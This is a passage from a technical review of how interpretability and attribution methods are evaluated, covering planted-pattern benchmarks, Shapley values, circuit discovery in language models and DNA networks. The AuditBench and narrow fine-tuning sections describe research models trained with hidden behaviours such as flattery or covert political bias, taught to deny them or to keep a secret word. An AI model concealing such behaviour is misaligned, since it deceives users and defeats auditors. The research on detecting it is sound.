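Human annotations have the same problem as planted patterns. In *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023) trained a network to recognise lung conditions in chest X-rays. They then fine-tuned one version to keep its Grad-CAM heatmap inside the area that radiologists had outlined, and another to keep it outside. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the three networks had almost the same AUROC (0.84, 0.84 and 0.83). Grad-CAM's hit rate, which measures how often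 the heatmap points inside the outline, was 0.11 for the original network, 0.58 for the first fine-tuned version and 0.03 for the second.

If a test had used only one of these networks, its result for Grad-CAM would have depended on which one. Baniecki and colleagues conclude that such scores mainly evaluate the network. Their experiment supports the slightly weaker claim that the scores depend on the network and the method together. The fine-tuning acted directly on the heatmaps, so it may have changed them more than it changed the evidence the network relies on.

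### What checks on the network can rule out

High accuracy on new data shows that a network uses something that predicts the label. We can conclude that it uses the planted feature only if nothing else in the data predicts the label equally well. The experimenter can check for this by training very simple classifiers on other quantities that might predict the label, such as average degree in graphs or the share of G and C in DNA. If one of these classifiers matches the network's accuracy, that accuracy is not evidence that the network uses the planted feature.

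A control network trained without the planted feature can reveal rival features elsewhere in the input that also predict the label. The control networks of Bastings and colleagues scored at chance on texts with inserted shortcuts, so the rest of the text did not predict the label. Such a control can miss rivals that the planting itself creates. The difference in average degree, for example, comes from the planted house, so it is absent from graphs without houses and rings, and a control network trained on those graphs would not reveal it.

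Another kind of control tests the attribution method. Chaszczewicz describes a 2018 experiment in which researchers trained an image network on random labels, so it could only guess on new images. Many methods still produced sensible-looking heatmaps of a handwritten zero, very similar to those for a properly trained network. But Chaszczewicz cites later work showing that the particular task and architecture can cause a method to fail a related test, which randomises the weights, so one failure does not prove that the method always ignores the weights.

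The most direct check is to intervene on the planted feature, but the intervention must not change anything else that predicts the label. Suppose an experimenter removes the edge that distinguishes a house from a ring. The graph's average degree also falls, from 2.08 to 2, so the output should change whether the network detects houses or measures average degree. If the experimenter instead moves the edge to another part of the graph, the house still becomes a ring but the average degree stays at 2.08, so the output should change only if the network detects houses. Experimenters follow the same logic in DNA tests when they replace a motif with other bases of the same composition.

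If removing one copy does not change the output, removing all the suspected copies at once can show whether other evidence made up for the loss. But even when the experimenter knows exactly what the network computes, it may be unclear what score each copy should get.

### Two motifs and several correct answers

Suppose a DNA sequence contains motifs A and B, and a network outputs 1 if a condition is met and 0 otherwise. Under an OR rule, either motif is enough. Under an AND rule, the network requires both. The deletion score of A is its occlusion score:

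deletion score of A = f(A, B) − f(B)

Shapley values, which come from game theory, average the effect of A over the orders in which one could add the motifs, and here there are only two:

Shapley value of A = ½ [f(A) − f(none)] + ½ [f(A, B) − f(B)]

Under the OR rule, this is ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = ½. Under the AND rule, it is ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = ½. One can also ask for the smallest sets of motifs that preserve the output on their own. The table adds two other networks for comparison:

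| What the network computes | Deletion scores of A and B | Shapley values of A and B | Smallest sufficient sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if A or B is present | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ | {A} and {B} |
| 1 if A and B are both present | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ | {A, B} |
| ½ for each motif present | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ | {A, B} |
| The same output for every sequence | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | The empty set |

Each of these scores is correct under its own definition, but none distinguishes all the networks. Deletion gives the same result for the OR network as for a network that ignores both motifs. Shapley values are identical for the first three networks. Sufficient sets distinguish OR from AND, but not AND from a network that adds up the motifs.

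The choice of answer key therefore decides which methods do well:

- **Deletion scores** favour occlusion by definition. Gradient-times-input also gets full marks if the network computes OR as 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) and AND as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT give ½ to each motif in both networks, so every one of their scores is off by ½.
- **Shapley values** reverse this result. On the same two networks, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT are exactly right, and occlusion and gradient-times-input are off by ½ for each motif.
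- **Sufficient sets** favour methods that search for them directly, such as the sufficient input subsets in *seqgra*.
- **Motif positions**, the usual key in DNA tests, accept any method that ranks both motifs above the background. Under AND, all of these methods can do this. Under OR, occlusion and ISM give both motifs zero and do no better than chance, while a method that returns only {A} finds half of the marked bases.

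Scoring by motif positions thus favours methods that share credit between redundant motifs. This is one reason ISM's lower score on realistic simulated DNA was hard to interpret.

Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, makes a similar argument about text. An invented model gives a film review a score of 0.9 if it contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. A review that contains both "good" and "nice", but not "very good", gets 0.7. The smallest sufficient set is "nice" alone. The Shapley values are 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good", because the review would still score 0.6 without "nice". Deletion gives a third answer, 0.1 for "nice" and 0 for "good".

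Camburu also shows that sufficient sets can leave out evidence that the model uses. Another invented model adds up the sentiment about each aspect of a beer. In a review that calls the appearance amazing, the smell good and the taste bad, the smell and the taste cancel out, so the smallest sufficient set contains only the appearance. The Shapley values give weight to the words about smell and taste, but they make taste look much less important than it is. Camburu concludes that users should choose the type of explanation that suits their purpose, and criticises earlier comparisons for implying that only one answer is correct.

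### Shapley values as the answer key

In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values Approximation*, Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019) tested attribution methods on simulated DNA from the GATA1 and TAL1 benchmark of Shrikumar and colleagues. They compared each method's scores with the Shapley values of the trained network and did not use the motif positions.

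Exact Shapley values cannot feasibly be computed for a sequence of 200 bases, because that would require the network's output for every subset of the bases. Ancona and colleagues estimated the values by random sampling, running about 800,000 iterations for each of 50 sequences until the estimates converged. They then measured how far each method's scores were from these estimates and how well the two rankings agreed.

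DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel in the dense layer was the best of the backpropagation-based methods. Shrikumar and colleagues had recommended this combination after comparing methods on the motifs themselves. The Shapley values describe the network whether or not it uses the motifs, so DeepLIFT's good result here does not depend on whether the network learned the planted rule.

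Only sampling methods and DASP, which Ancona and colleagues introduced in the paper, came closer to the Shapley values, as expected of methods built to estimate them. RevealCancel also approximates Shapley values within each layer, which gives it an advantage when they are the answer key. The calculation represents a missing base by zeros, and shuffled references might have led to different Shapley values and a different ranking.

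The theoretical case for Shapley values rests on five properties. The scores should add up to the total change in output, and a feature that has no effect should get zero. Interchangeable features should get equal scores, and nearly identical inputs should get nearly identical explanations. Finally, if a network's output is a weighted sum of two other networks' outputs, its attributions should be the same weighted sum of their attributions. Ancona and colleagues state that only Shapley values have all five properties.

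In the two-motif example, adding both motifs raises the output by 1 under either OR or AND, and the motifs are interchangeable, so any method with these properties must give each motif ½. A biologist therefore can't learn from these scores whether a gene needs one motif or both.

Deletion and Shapley values give the same answer key for linear networks. Ancona and colleagues prove that with a reference of zero, occlusion, gradient-times-input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT all return exact Shapley values on such networks. The two answer keys can differ only if the benchmark includes interactions between features.

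### Which ground truth matters

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* that a fair evaluation has to take the network into account. An answer key that depends only on the input stays the same when someone replaces the network with one that works differently. They call the requirement that the evaluation respond to such a change "model relativism".

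They also object to using one answer key for every input, as some benchmarks do by treating a linear model's weights as the correct scores. For the model 2x₁ − x₂, this key ranks x₁ as more important because its weight is larger in magnitude. But at x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 3, the two terms contribute 1 and −3, so x₂ has the greater influence on this output. Measures that compare only rankings are cruder still, because they give an explanation the same score whether the model's weights are 0.99 and 0.01 or 0.99 and 0.98.

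The intervention-based key of Miró-Nicolau and colleagues meets this requirement. But Rawal and colleagues distrust interventions, because the altered inputs may be unrealistic and the test may favour methods that make the same kind of change. Their alternative, AXE, measures how well an explanation's top-ranked features predict the network's output across a dataset. This avoids unrealistic inputs, but it can't distinguish between two features that always occur together. In the graphs with houses and rings, the planted pattern and the average degree both predict the output perfectly, so AXE would rate them equally whichever one the network used.

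The artificial bird images that Miró-Nicolau and colleagues build on include birds with missing parts in the training set, so removing a wing produces the kind of image the network was trained on. This largely resolves the concern about unrealistic inputs. The approach also works with inaccurate networks, since it measures only what influences their outputs. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues include a time-series classifier with an F1 score of 0.63, which would be too inaccurate for a test that relies on planted motifs.

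The concern about favouring similar methods remains, since the key for the birds uses the occlusion formula. For tabular data, the intervention lowers one feature by a single step of 0.01, which makes the key almost proportional to the gradient. One of their tasks shows how much this matters. An input is positive if

0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2) > 0.6

When all three features are 1, the sum is 0.875. Lowering x₁ to 0.99 changes the sum by less than 0.0001, so the key for a network that has learned this rule would give x₁ an importance close to zero. Lowering x₁ to 0 reduces the sum to 0.375 and reverses the answer. Both results come from interventions on the same network, and an experimenter has to decide which one the attribution method should reproduce.

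Data-level truth is more useful when the aim is to learn biology. A biologist uses the network to find the bases that regulate a gene. If the network relies on the share of G and C, a faithful heatmap will show this but fail to find the motif. The biologist needs a network and an attribution method that together find motifs, and scoring against planted positions tests that combination. The dependence on the network that Baniecki and colleagues warn about is an advantage here, because a better network should improve the result. For example, Koo and Ploenzke obtained better maps by changing the activation function and keeping the attribution methods the same.

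By contrast, an auditor who wants to know whether a network bases its decisions on race or sex needs model-level truth. Rawal and colleagues describe "fairwashing", in which someone produces explanations that hide a model's use of such attributes. Knowing which features ought to determine the decision would not expose fairwashing.

Developers improving a DNA pipeline can use both kinds of truth on the same networks. If a heatmap misses the planted motifs but agrees with well-designed interventions, the network probably needs better training data or a different architecture. If the interventions show that the network relies on the motifs but the heatmap misses them, the attribution method or its settings need to be changed.

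## Checking whether a ranking carries over to ordinary models

Most people who use an attribution method apply it to a network in which nobody planted anything. A ranking from a planted test helps them only if the methods rank similarly on these ordinary networks. This is hard to check because researchers don't know the correct attributions for an ordinary network and have to score the methods in some other way. If the two rankings differ, the cause may be either the change of network or the change of scoring.

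### One planted circuit and four language models

*MIB*, a 2025 benchmark, offers the most direct comparison. It tests circuit discovery methods on one small transformer trained to contain a known circuit for indirect object identification, and on four ordinary language models ranging from GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) to Llama-3.1 (8 billion). All four ordinary models are tested on the same task, and some are also tested on arithmetic or multiple-choice questions.

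For the planted circuit, the score is the AUROC over edges. In the ordinary models nobody knows the true edges, so *MIB* measures how well a circuit works on its own. It replaces the activations outside the circuit with their values on a counterfactual input, such as a sentence with a different answer. It then records m, the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the counterfactual's answer. The faithfulness of a circuit C is

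f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

where N is the full model and ∅ is the empty circuit, in which every component has its counterfactual value. Suppose m is 4 for the full model and −2 for the empty circuit. A circuit with m = 1 has a faithfulness of 0.5. A circuit with m = 5 has a faithfulness of 1.17, which can happen if it leaves out components that push the model towards the wrong answer.

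Each method supplies circuits of many sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the edges to all of them. Plotting f against k, the share of edges in the circuit, gives a curve, and *MIB* computes two areas from it:

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well a method finds components that help the model answer correctly, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how closely the circuits reproduce the model's behaviour, including its weaknesses, and 0 is best. A faithfulness of 1.17 therefore improves CPR but worsens CMD.

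Small differences in CMD can matter. If a method's circuits do nothing until they contain 3 per cent of the edges and work perfectly from then on, its CMD is 0.03. A method that needs only 1 per cent gets 0.01, a big improvement for someone who wants a small circuit.

These are the results for indirect object identification. The first column of figures is AUROC, where higher is better, and the others are CMD, where lower is better. A dash means the method needed too much compute to run or has no reported result.

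| Method | Planted circuit | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 | Gemma-2 | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP with integrated gradients, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP, mean values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| EAP, optimised values | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 | – | – |
| Learned edge mask (UGS) | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – |
| EAP, counterfactual values | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
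| EAP with integrated gradients, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Node attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Node attribution patching | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

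One version of EAP with integrated gradients interpolates between the counterfactual and original input embeddings, and the other interpolates between the activations at each layer. The activation version ranked first on the planted circuit and at or near the top on the ordinary models. But the input version, which *MIB* found best on average across the ordinary models and tasks, tied for sixth of the ten methods on the planted circuit.

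The rankings of two other methods changed more. Exact edge patching, which replaces one edge at a time and measures the effect directly, was the worst method on the planted circuit and the best on GPT-2 small. Information flow routes, which looks for components whose output resembles the next component's input, did as well as the input version on the planted circuit but worse than random scores on Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1.

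The rank correlations calculated from these figures are −0.03 between the planted and GPT-2 columns and 0.65 between the planted and Qwen columns. Exact edge patching strongly affects these numbers, and *MIB* ran it on fewer examples because it is slow. Without it, the correlations are 0.35 and 0.58, while the correlation between GPT-2 and Qwen is 0.89. These figures are rough because they come from nine methods and a single planted network, but they suggest that the planted circuit is a worse guide to either model than the other model is.

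Part of the disagreement probably comes from the scoring. EAP did better with mean values than with counterfactual ones on the planted circuit, but worse in all 11 combinations of ordinary model and task. *MIB* describes the result on ordinary models as expected, because the evaluation inserts counterfactual values and so favours methods that do the same. Computing CMD on the planted model too would help, because a difference in scoring could then not explain any change in CMD rankings between the planted and ordinary models.

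Exact edge patching doesn't use gradients, so small gradients, a possible problem in semi-synthetic transformers, can't explain why it came last. *MIB* points to a more general weakness, which is that the method measures each edge separately and so may not predict what happens when many edges change together.

### New methods without a planted score

Later work has mostly extended the comparison on ordinary models. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on the same benchmark, in which three teams entered eight circuit discovery methods. One team combined the scores of several existing methods. Another filtered out edges whose scores were positive on some samples and negative on others. The third scored whole paths from input to output. None of the new methods has a score on the planted circuit.

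The competition did show that results may not carry over between ordinary models either. The path method had a CMD of 0.02 for indirect object identification on GPT-2 small and 0.57 on Qwen-2.5. The method that filters out unstable edges was among the best on most tasks, but on multiple-choice questions with Llama-3.1 it scored 0.45, against 0.09 for the best older method. A planted benchmark that fails to predict performance on some language model may therefore be no worse than one built on another language model.

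The choice between CPR and CMD also matters. On Gemma-2, the input version of EAP with integrated gradients had a CPR of 3.20 for indirect object identification, so its circuits favoured the correct answer much more strongly than the full model did. Its CMD on the same task was 0.04. The two scores must come from different sets of circuits, because an average faithfulness of 3.2 implies a CMD of at least 2.2. Presumably the CPR circuits contain the edges with the most positive scores, and the CMD circuits contain the edges with the largest absolute scores. A high CPR is therefore weak evidence that a circuit describes how the model normally works.

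### When fine-tuning makes the answer too easy to find

The training method for semi-synthetic transformers does not scale, so researchers who want a large language model with a known answer usually fine-tune an existing model on a narrow set of examples. This fine-tuning can leave traces that are much easier to find than what a model learns in ordinary training.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 such models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Their makers had fine-tuned them to believe false facts, give bad advice, love cats or keep a word secret in a guessing game. The test ran each model on 10,000 ordinary texts, before and after fine-tuning, and computed an average difference at each of the first five tokens:

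δ = average of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before)

δ contained information about the fine-tuning even though the texts had nothing to do with it. For a model trained on false facts about baking, translating δ into tokens gave words such as "Culinary". Adding a multiple of δ to a model's activations made it write text that resembled the fine-tuning data. An AI agent with these results identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91 per cent of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39 per cent, even with ten times as many questions.

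Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If all the training examples share a topic, the model can reduce its loss by representing that topic on every input. To test this, they reset the activations along δ to their values from before fine-tuning. The models then did worse on the fine-tuning data, and two of the three tested did better on ordinary text. Chat tuning, which uses much more varied data, left few or no detectable traces. They conclude that the signals in narrowly fine-tuned models are artificially strong.

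A benchmark built on such models could give a high score to a method that picks up this constant signal but shows nothing about how the model produces the planted behaviour. Mixing in just one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning examples weakened the traces considerably. But one small Llama model then also learned the false facts less firmly, so an experimenter has to check that the model still gives the planted answer. The protocol with inserted shortcut words is probably less affected, because five sixths of its training data are the original texts.

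Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) show in *AuditBench* that how a behaviour is planted can also change which tools look useful. They fine-tuned 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests. Half the models learned their behaviour from synthetic documents describing it, and half from conversations demonstrating it. The researchers then gave each model either weaker or stronger training not to admit its behaviour.

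An AI agent tried to identify each behaviour, with and without various tools. Five of the tools work on the model's internal activations. Most of these steer the model or translate its activations into words or features, so they are not attribution methods, but the lesson about benchmarks applies to attribution methods too. With the weaker concealment training, the internal tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models trained on documents, but left it at about 34 per cent on models trained on conversations. With the stronger concealment training, the tools made the agent slightly worse on both kinds of model.

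A benchmark with only the first kind of model would have made the internal tools look clearly useful. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore warn against training all the test models the same way. The same concern applies to circuit benchmarks, since InterpBench's models were all trained with variants of one procedure and MIB includes only one planted model.

### A fix that carried over

A planted test can also help researchers find out why a method fails, and they can then test the fix elsewhere. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, from October 2026, did this for training-data attribution, which scores training documents by their influence on a model's answer. Its Controlled Attribution Benchmark fine-tunes a 4-billion-parameter language model on made-up facts, for example that a certain function always returns the same value. The model can only have learned such a fact from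 the documents that state it, so a good method should rank those documents first.

Most gradient-based methods did badly, and the better ones got worse as the number of documents per fact increased. One cause was the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident, as with EAP on InterpBench. If p is the probability of the correct token, then

gradient of −log p = (1 − p) × gradient of −log[p / (1 − p)]

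The tokens that state a well-learned fact therefore count for very little. Using the loss on the right, the negative log-odds, fixes this. The second cause was that a document's score was an average over all its tokens, although only a few stated the fact. The remedy is to average only the highest-scoring tokens, for example the top ten.

In one test, each fact had 50 documents, and the training data also contained irrelevant documents that imitated the test questions. A method that compares gradients directly found 1 per cent of the right documents. Changing only the loss raised this to 35 per cent, and using only the top ten tokens, with the original loss, raised it from 1 to 30 per cent. With both changes, the method found all of the right documents.

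The outside check used FTRACE-TREX, a benchmark from other researchers. The experimenters removed the documents that a method ranked highest, retrained the model and measured how far its accuracy on factual questions fell. A larger fall means that the method found documents that mattered more. For TRAK, the new loss increased the fall from 8 to 40 per cent. For EK-FAC, which was already the best of the three methods tested, both changes together increased it from 30 to 46 per cent.

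The new loss accounted for most of the improvement. With it, using only the top ten tokens changed the result by at most six points, sometimes for the worse. This makes sense because the factor 1 − p appears in any model trained with cross-entropy, whereas the share of a document that carries a fact depends on the documents. An explanation of why a method fails may carry over better than a ranking, if the cause is also present in ordinary models. Similarly, Grad-CAM was weak on realistic simulated DNA because its formula includes averaging.

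### Real DNA without planted motifs

In genomics, researchers can compare attributions with what biologists know about real DNA, but they rarely do so systematically. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to survey 3,575 papers that applied interpretation methods to genomic data. Researchers used only one method in 86 per cent of the papers, and they checked the interpretation with laboratory experiments in 2.81 per cent.

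Zhou and colleagues then ran five methods on three large DNA networks that predict protein binding. The methods often disagreed. ISM and LIME agreed best over whole sequences, but their average rank correlation was only 0.373. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients agreed best on the most important positions, with an average Jaccard similarity of 0.494. Zhou and colleagues take this to mean that the methods agree on fewer than half of these positions, but two lists of 20 positions with that similarity share about 13.

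They also masked the highest-scoring bases and recorded how quickly the prediction fell. On one of the networks, integrated gradients did best for most proteins. For the protein CTCF, the prediction fell fastest with ISM, and DeepLIFT was one of the two methods with the slowest drop. In the simulation by Prakash and colleagues, DeepLIFT ranked first, and integrated gradients sometimes did worse than gradient-times-input.

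The ranking from simulated DNA therefore did not carry over, but it's unclear why. The networks had different architectures, the two studies measured different things, and masked DNA may be an unfamiliar input. Masking hardly lowered the prediction for SP1 and TBP, whose binding Han and Kim could predict fairly well by counting short strings, so there may be no short list of bases that an attribution method should find for them.

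Ozbulak and colleagues also worked with real human DNA. They tested whether methods could locate mutations that stop a network from recognising the start of a protein. They made the mutations on a computer and nobody measured their effects in a cell, so the test concerns the network's behaviour.

The results depended strongly on the kind of mutation. Some mutations create a stop codon, three letters that end the protein too early. The best method, layer-wise relevance propagation, located 97.9 per cent of these mutations. It located 3.3 per cent of the other mutations in the same region, and none of the seven methods located more than 3.6 per cent. Picking positions at random would locate about 1.5 per cent.

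Ozbulak and colleagues do not settle what causes this gap, but the answer key may contribute to it. Suppose a mutation changes the logit from 0.1 to −0.1. This reverses the prediction, but another base that contributes −3 would still be the strongest evidence against a start site, so a faithful method should score that base above the mutated one. The problem would seldom arise with stop codons, because a stop codon is strong evidence by itself.

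### Comparing attributions with laboratory measurements

A reporter assay measures how strongly a short piece of DNA activates a gene whose activity is easy to record. A massively parallel reporter assay tests many sequences at once. If these include every single-letter change to a regulatory element, the experiment is the laboratory counterpart of ISM. The CAGI5 data, which *EvoAug* describes, cover 15 elements of 187 to 600 bases in this way.

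Measuring the effect of a mutation can reveal a base that matters for reasons nobody had thought of, whereas a simulation contains only the rules that the experimenter wrote or copied from known motifs. If a heatmap also highlights that base, the network has learned some real biology and the attribution method has recovered it.

The effects ISM predicts can agree well with measured ones. *Sequence–activity mapping and model-guided engineering of the phenol-responsive DmpR–Po σ54 promoter* (2026) trained networks on variants of a bacterial promoter, the stretch of DNA where a gene's transcription starts. The rank correlation between ISM's predicted effects and the measured ones was 0.843 for 264 substitutions in one regulatory region and 0.675 for 78 substitutions in another.

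The same work shows how an experiment's design can influence an attribution map. DeepSHAP also highlighted these two regions, but the experimenters had concentrated the variation in their sequences there, so the networks could learn little about the rest of the promoter. For this reason, the experimenters did not treat the map as an independent discovery.

Most such comparisons test the network more than the attribution method. For instance, *Single-cell spatial multi-omics and deep learning dissect enhancer-driven gene regulatory networks* (2024) drew its heatmaps with a SHAP method but compared only ISM's predictions with the measured effects of mutations, in six regulatory elements. Majdandzic and colleagues assessed their gradient correction only qualitatively on networks trained on experimental data.

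Studies that compare several attribution methods against measured effects are still hard to find, even among work from 2025 and 2026. *A comprehensive benchmark and guide for sequence-function interpretable deep learning models* (2025) covers 369 DNA accessibility datasets and concludes that different interpretation methods suit different situations. However, accessibility data do not directly measure the effect of each base.

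Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues (2024) made an earlier comparison in *Interpreting cis-regulatory mechanisms from genomic deep neural networks using surrogate models*. Their method, SQUID, makes 100,000 variants of a sequence with about 10 per cent of the letters changed, runs the network on all of them, and fits a simpler model to the outputs. This model adds up the letters' effects and passes the sum through a curve that can level off. The letters' effects serve as attribution scores. For one sequence with a binding site for the protein AP-1, a purely additive model explained 58 per cent of the variation in the network's outputs, while SQUID's model explained 86 per cent. SQUID also predicted the effects of single-letter variants better than established attribution methods.

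Despite this success, SQUID may not describe the network more faithfully than ISM does. ISM already gives the network's exact response to each single-letter change, so if SQUID's scores are closer to the true biological effects, they must differ from that response, probably by smoothing out irregularities. In *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026) explain that training rewards accurate predictions and does little to keep a network's output smooth between similar sequences. A biologist may prefer the smoothed scores, but someone who wants to know why the network made a particular prediction also needs the irregularities.

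Testing against measured mutations may also favour some methods by design. The review *Transformer models in genomics* notes that ISM comes closest to what biologists mean by the effect of a variant. Two binding sites in a cell can also be redundant, as in the two-motif OR rule, and a method that divides the credit between them would then score poorly.

The assay in *Massively parallel characterization and predictive modelling of neuronal regulatory variation* (2026) used 270-base fragments, separated from the packed DNA and distant regulatory elements that would influence them in the genome, so a base may matter in the genome but have no effect in the assay, or the reverse. In the same work, fine-tuning AlphaGenome on such data improved its predictions of the assay's results, so part of a mismatch with the assay can come from what the network learned to predict.

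Measurements in the genome itself avoid the artificial setting but are less precise. *Mapping functional non-coding variation in individual human genomes* (2026) compared a person's two copies of each chromosome. It calculated how much a network's contribution scores differed between the copies within 25 bases of each variant, and compared this with the measured difference in accessibility. But the experiment gives one measurement per accessible region, so all variants in a region get the same value. If only one of three variants in a region has an effect, a method that correctly gives the other two a score of zero will seem wrong about both.
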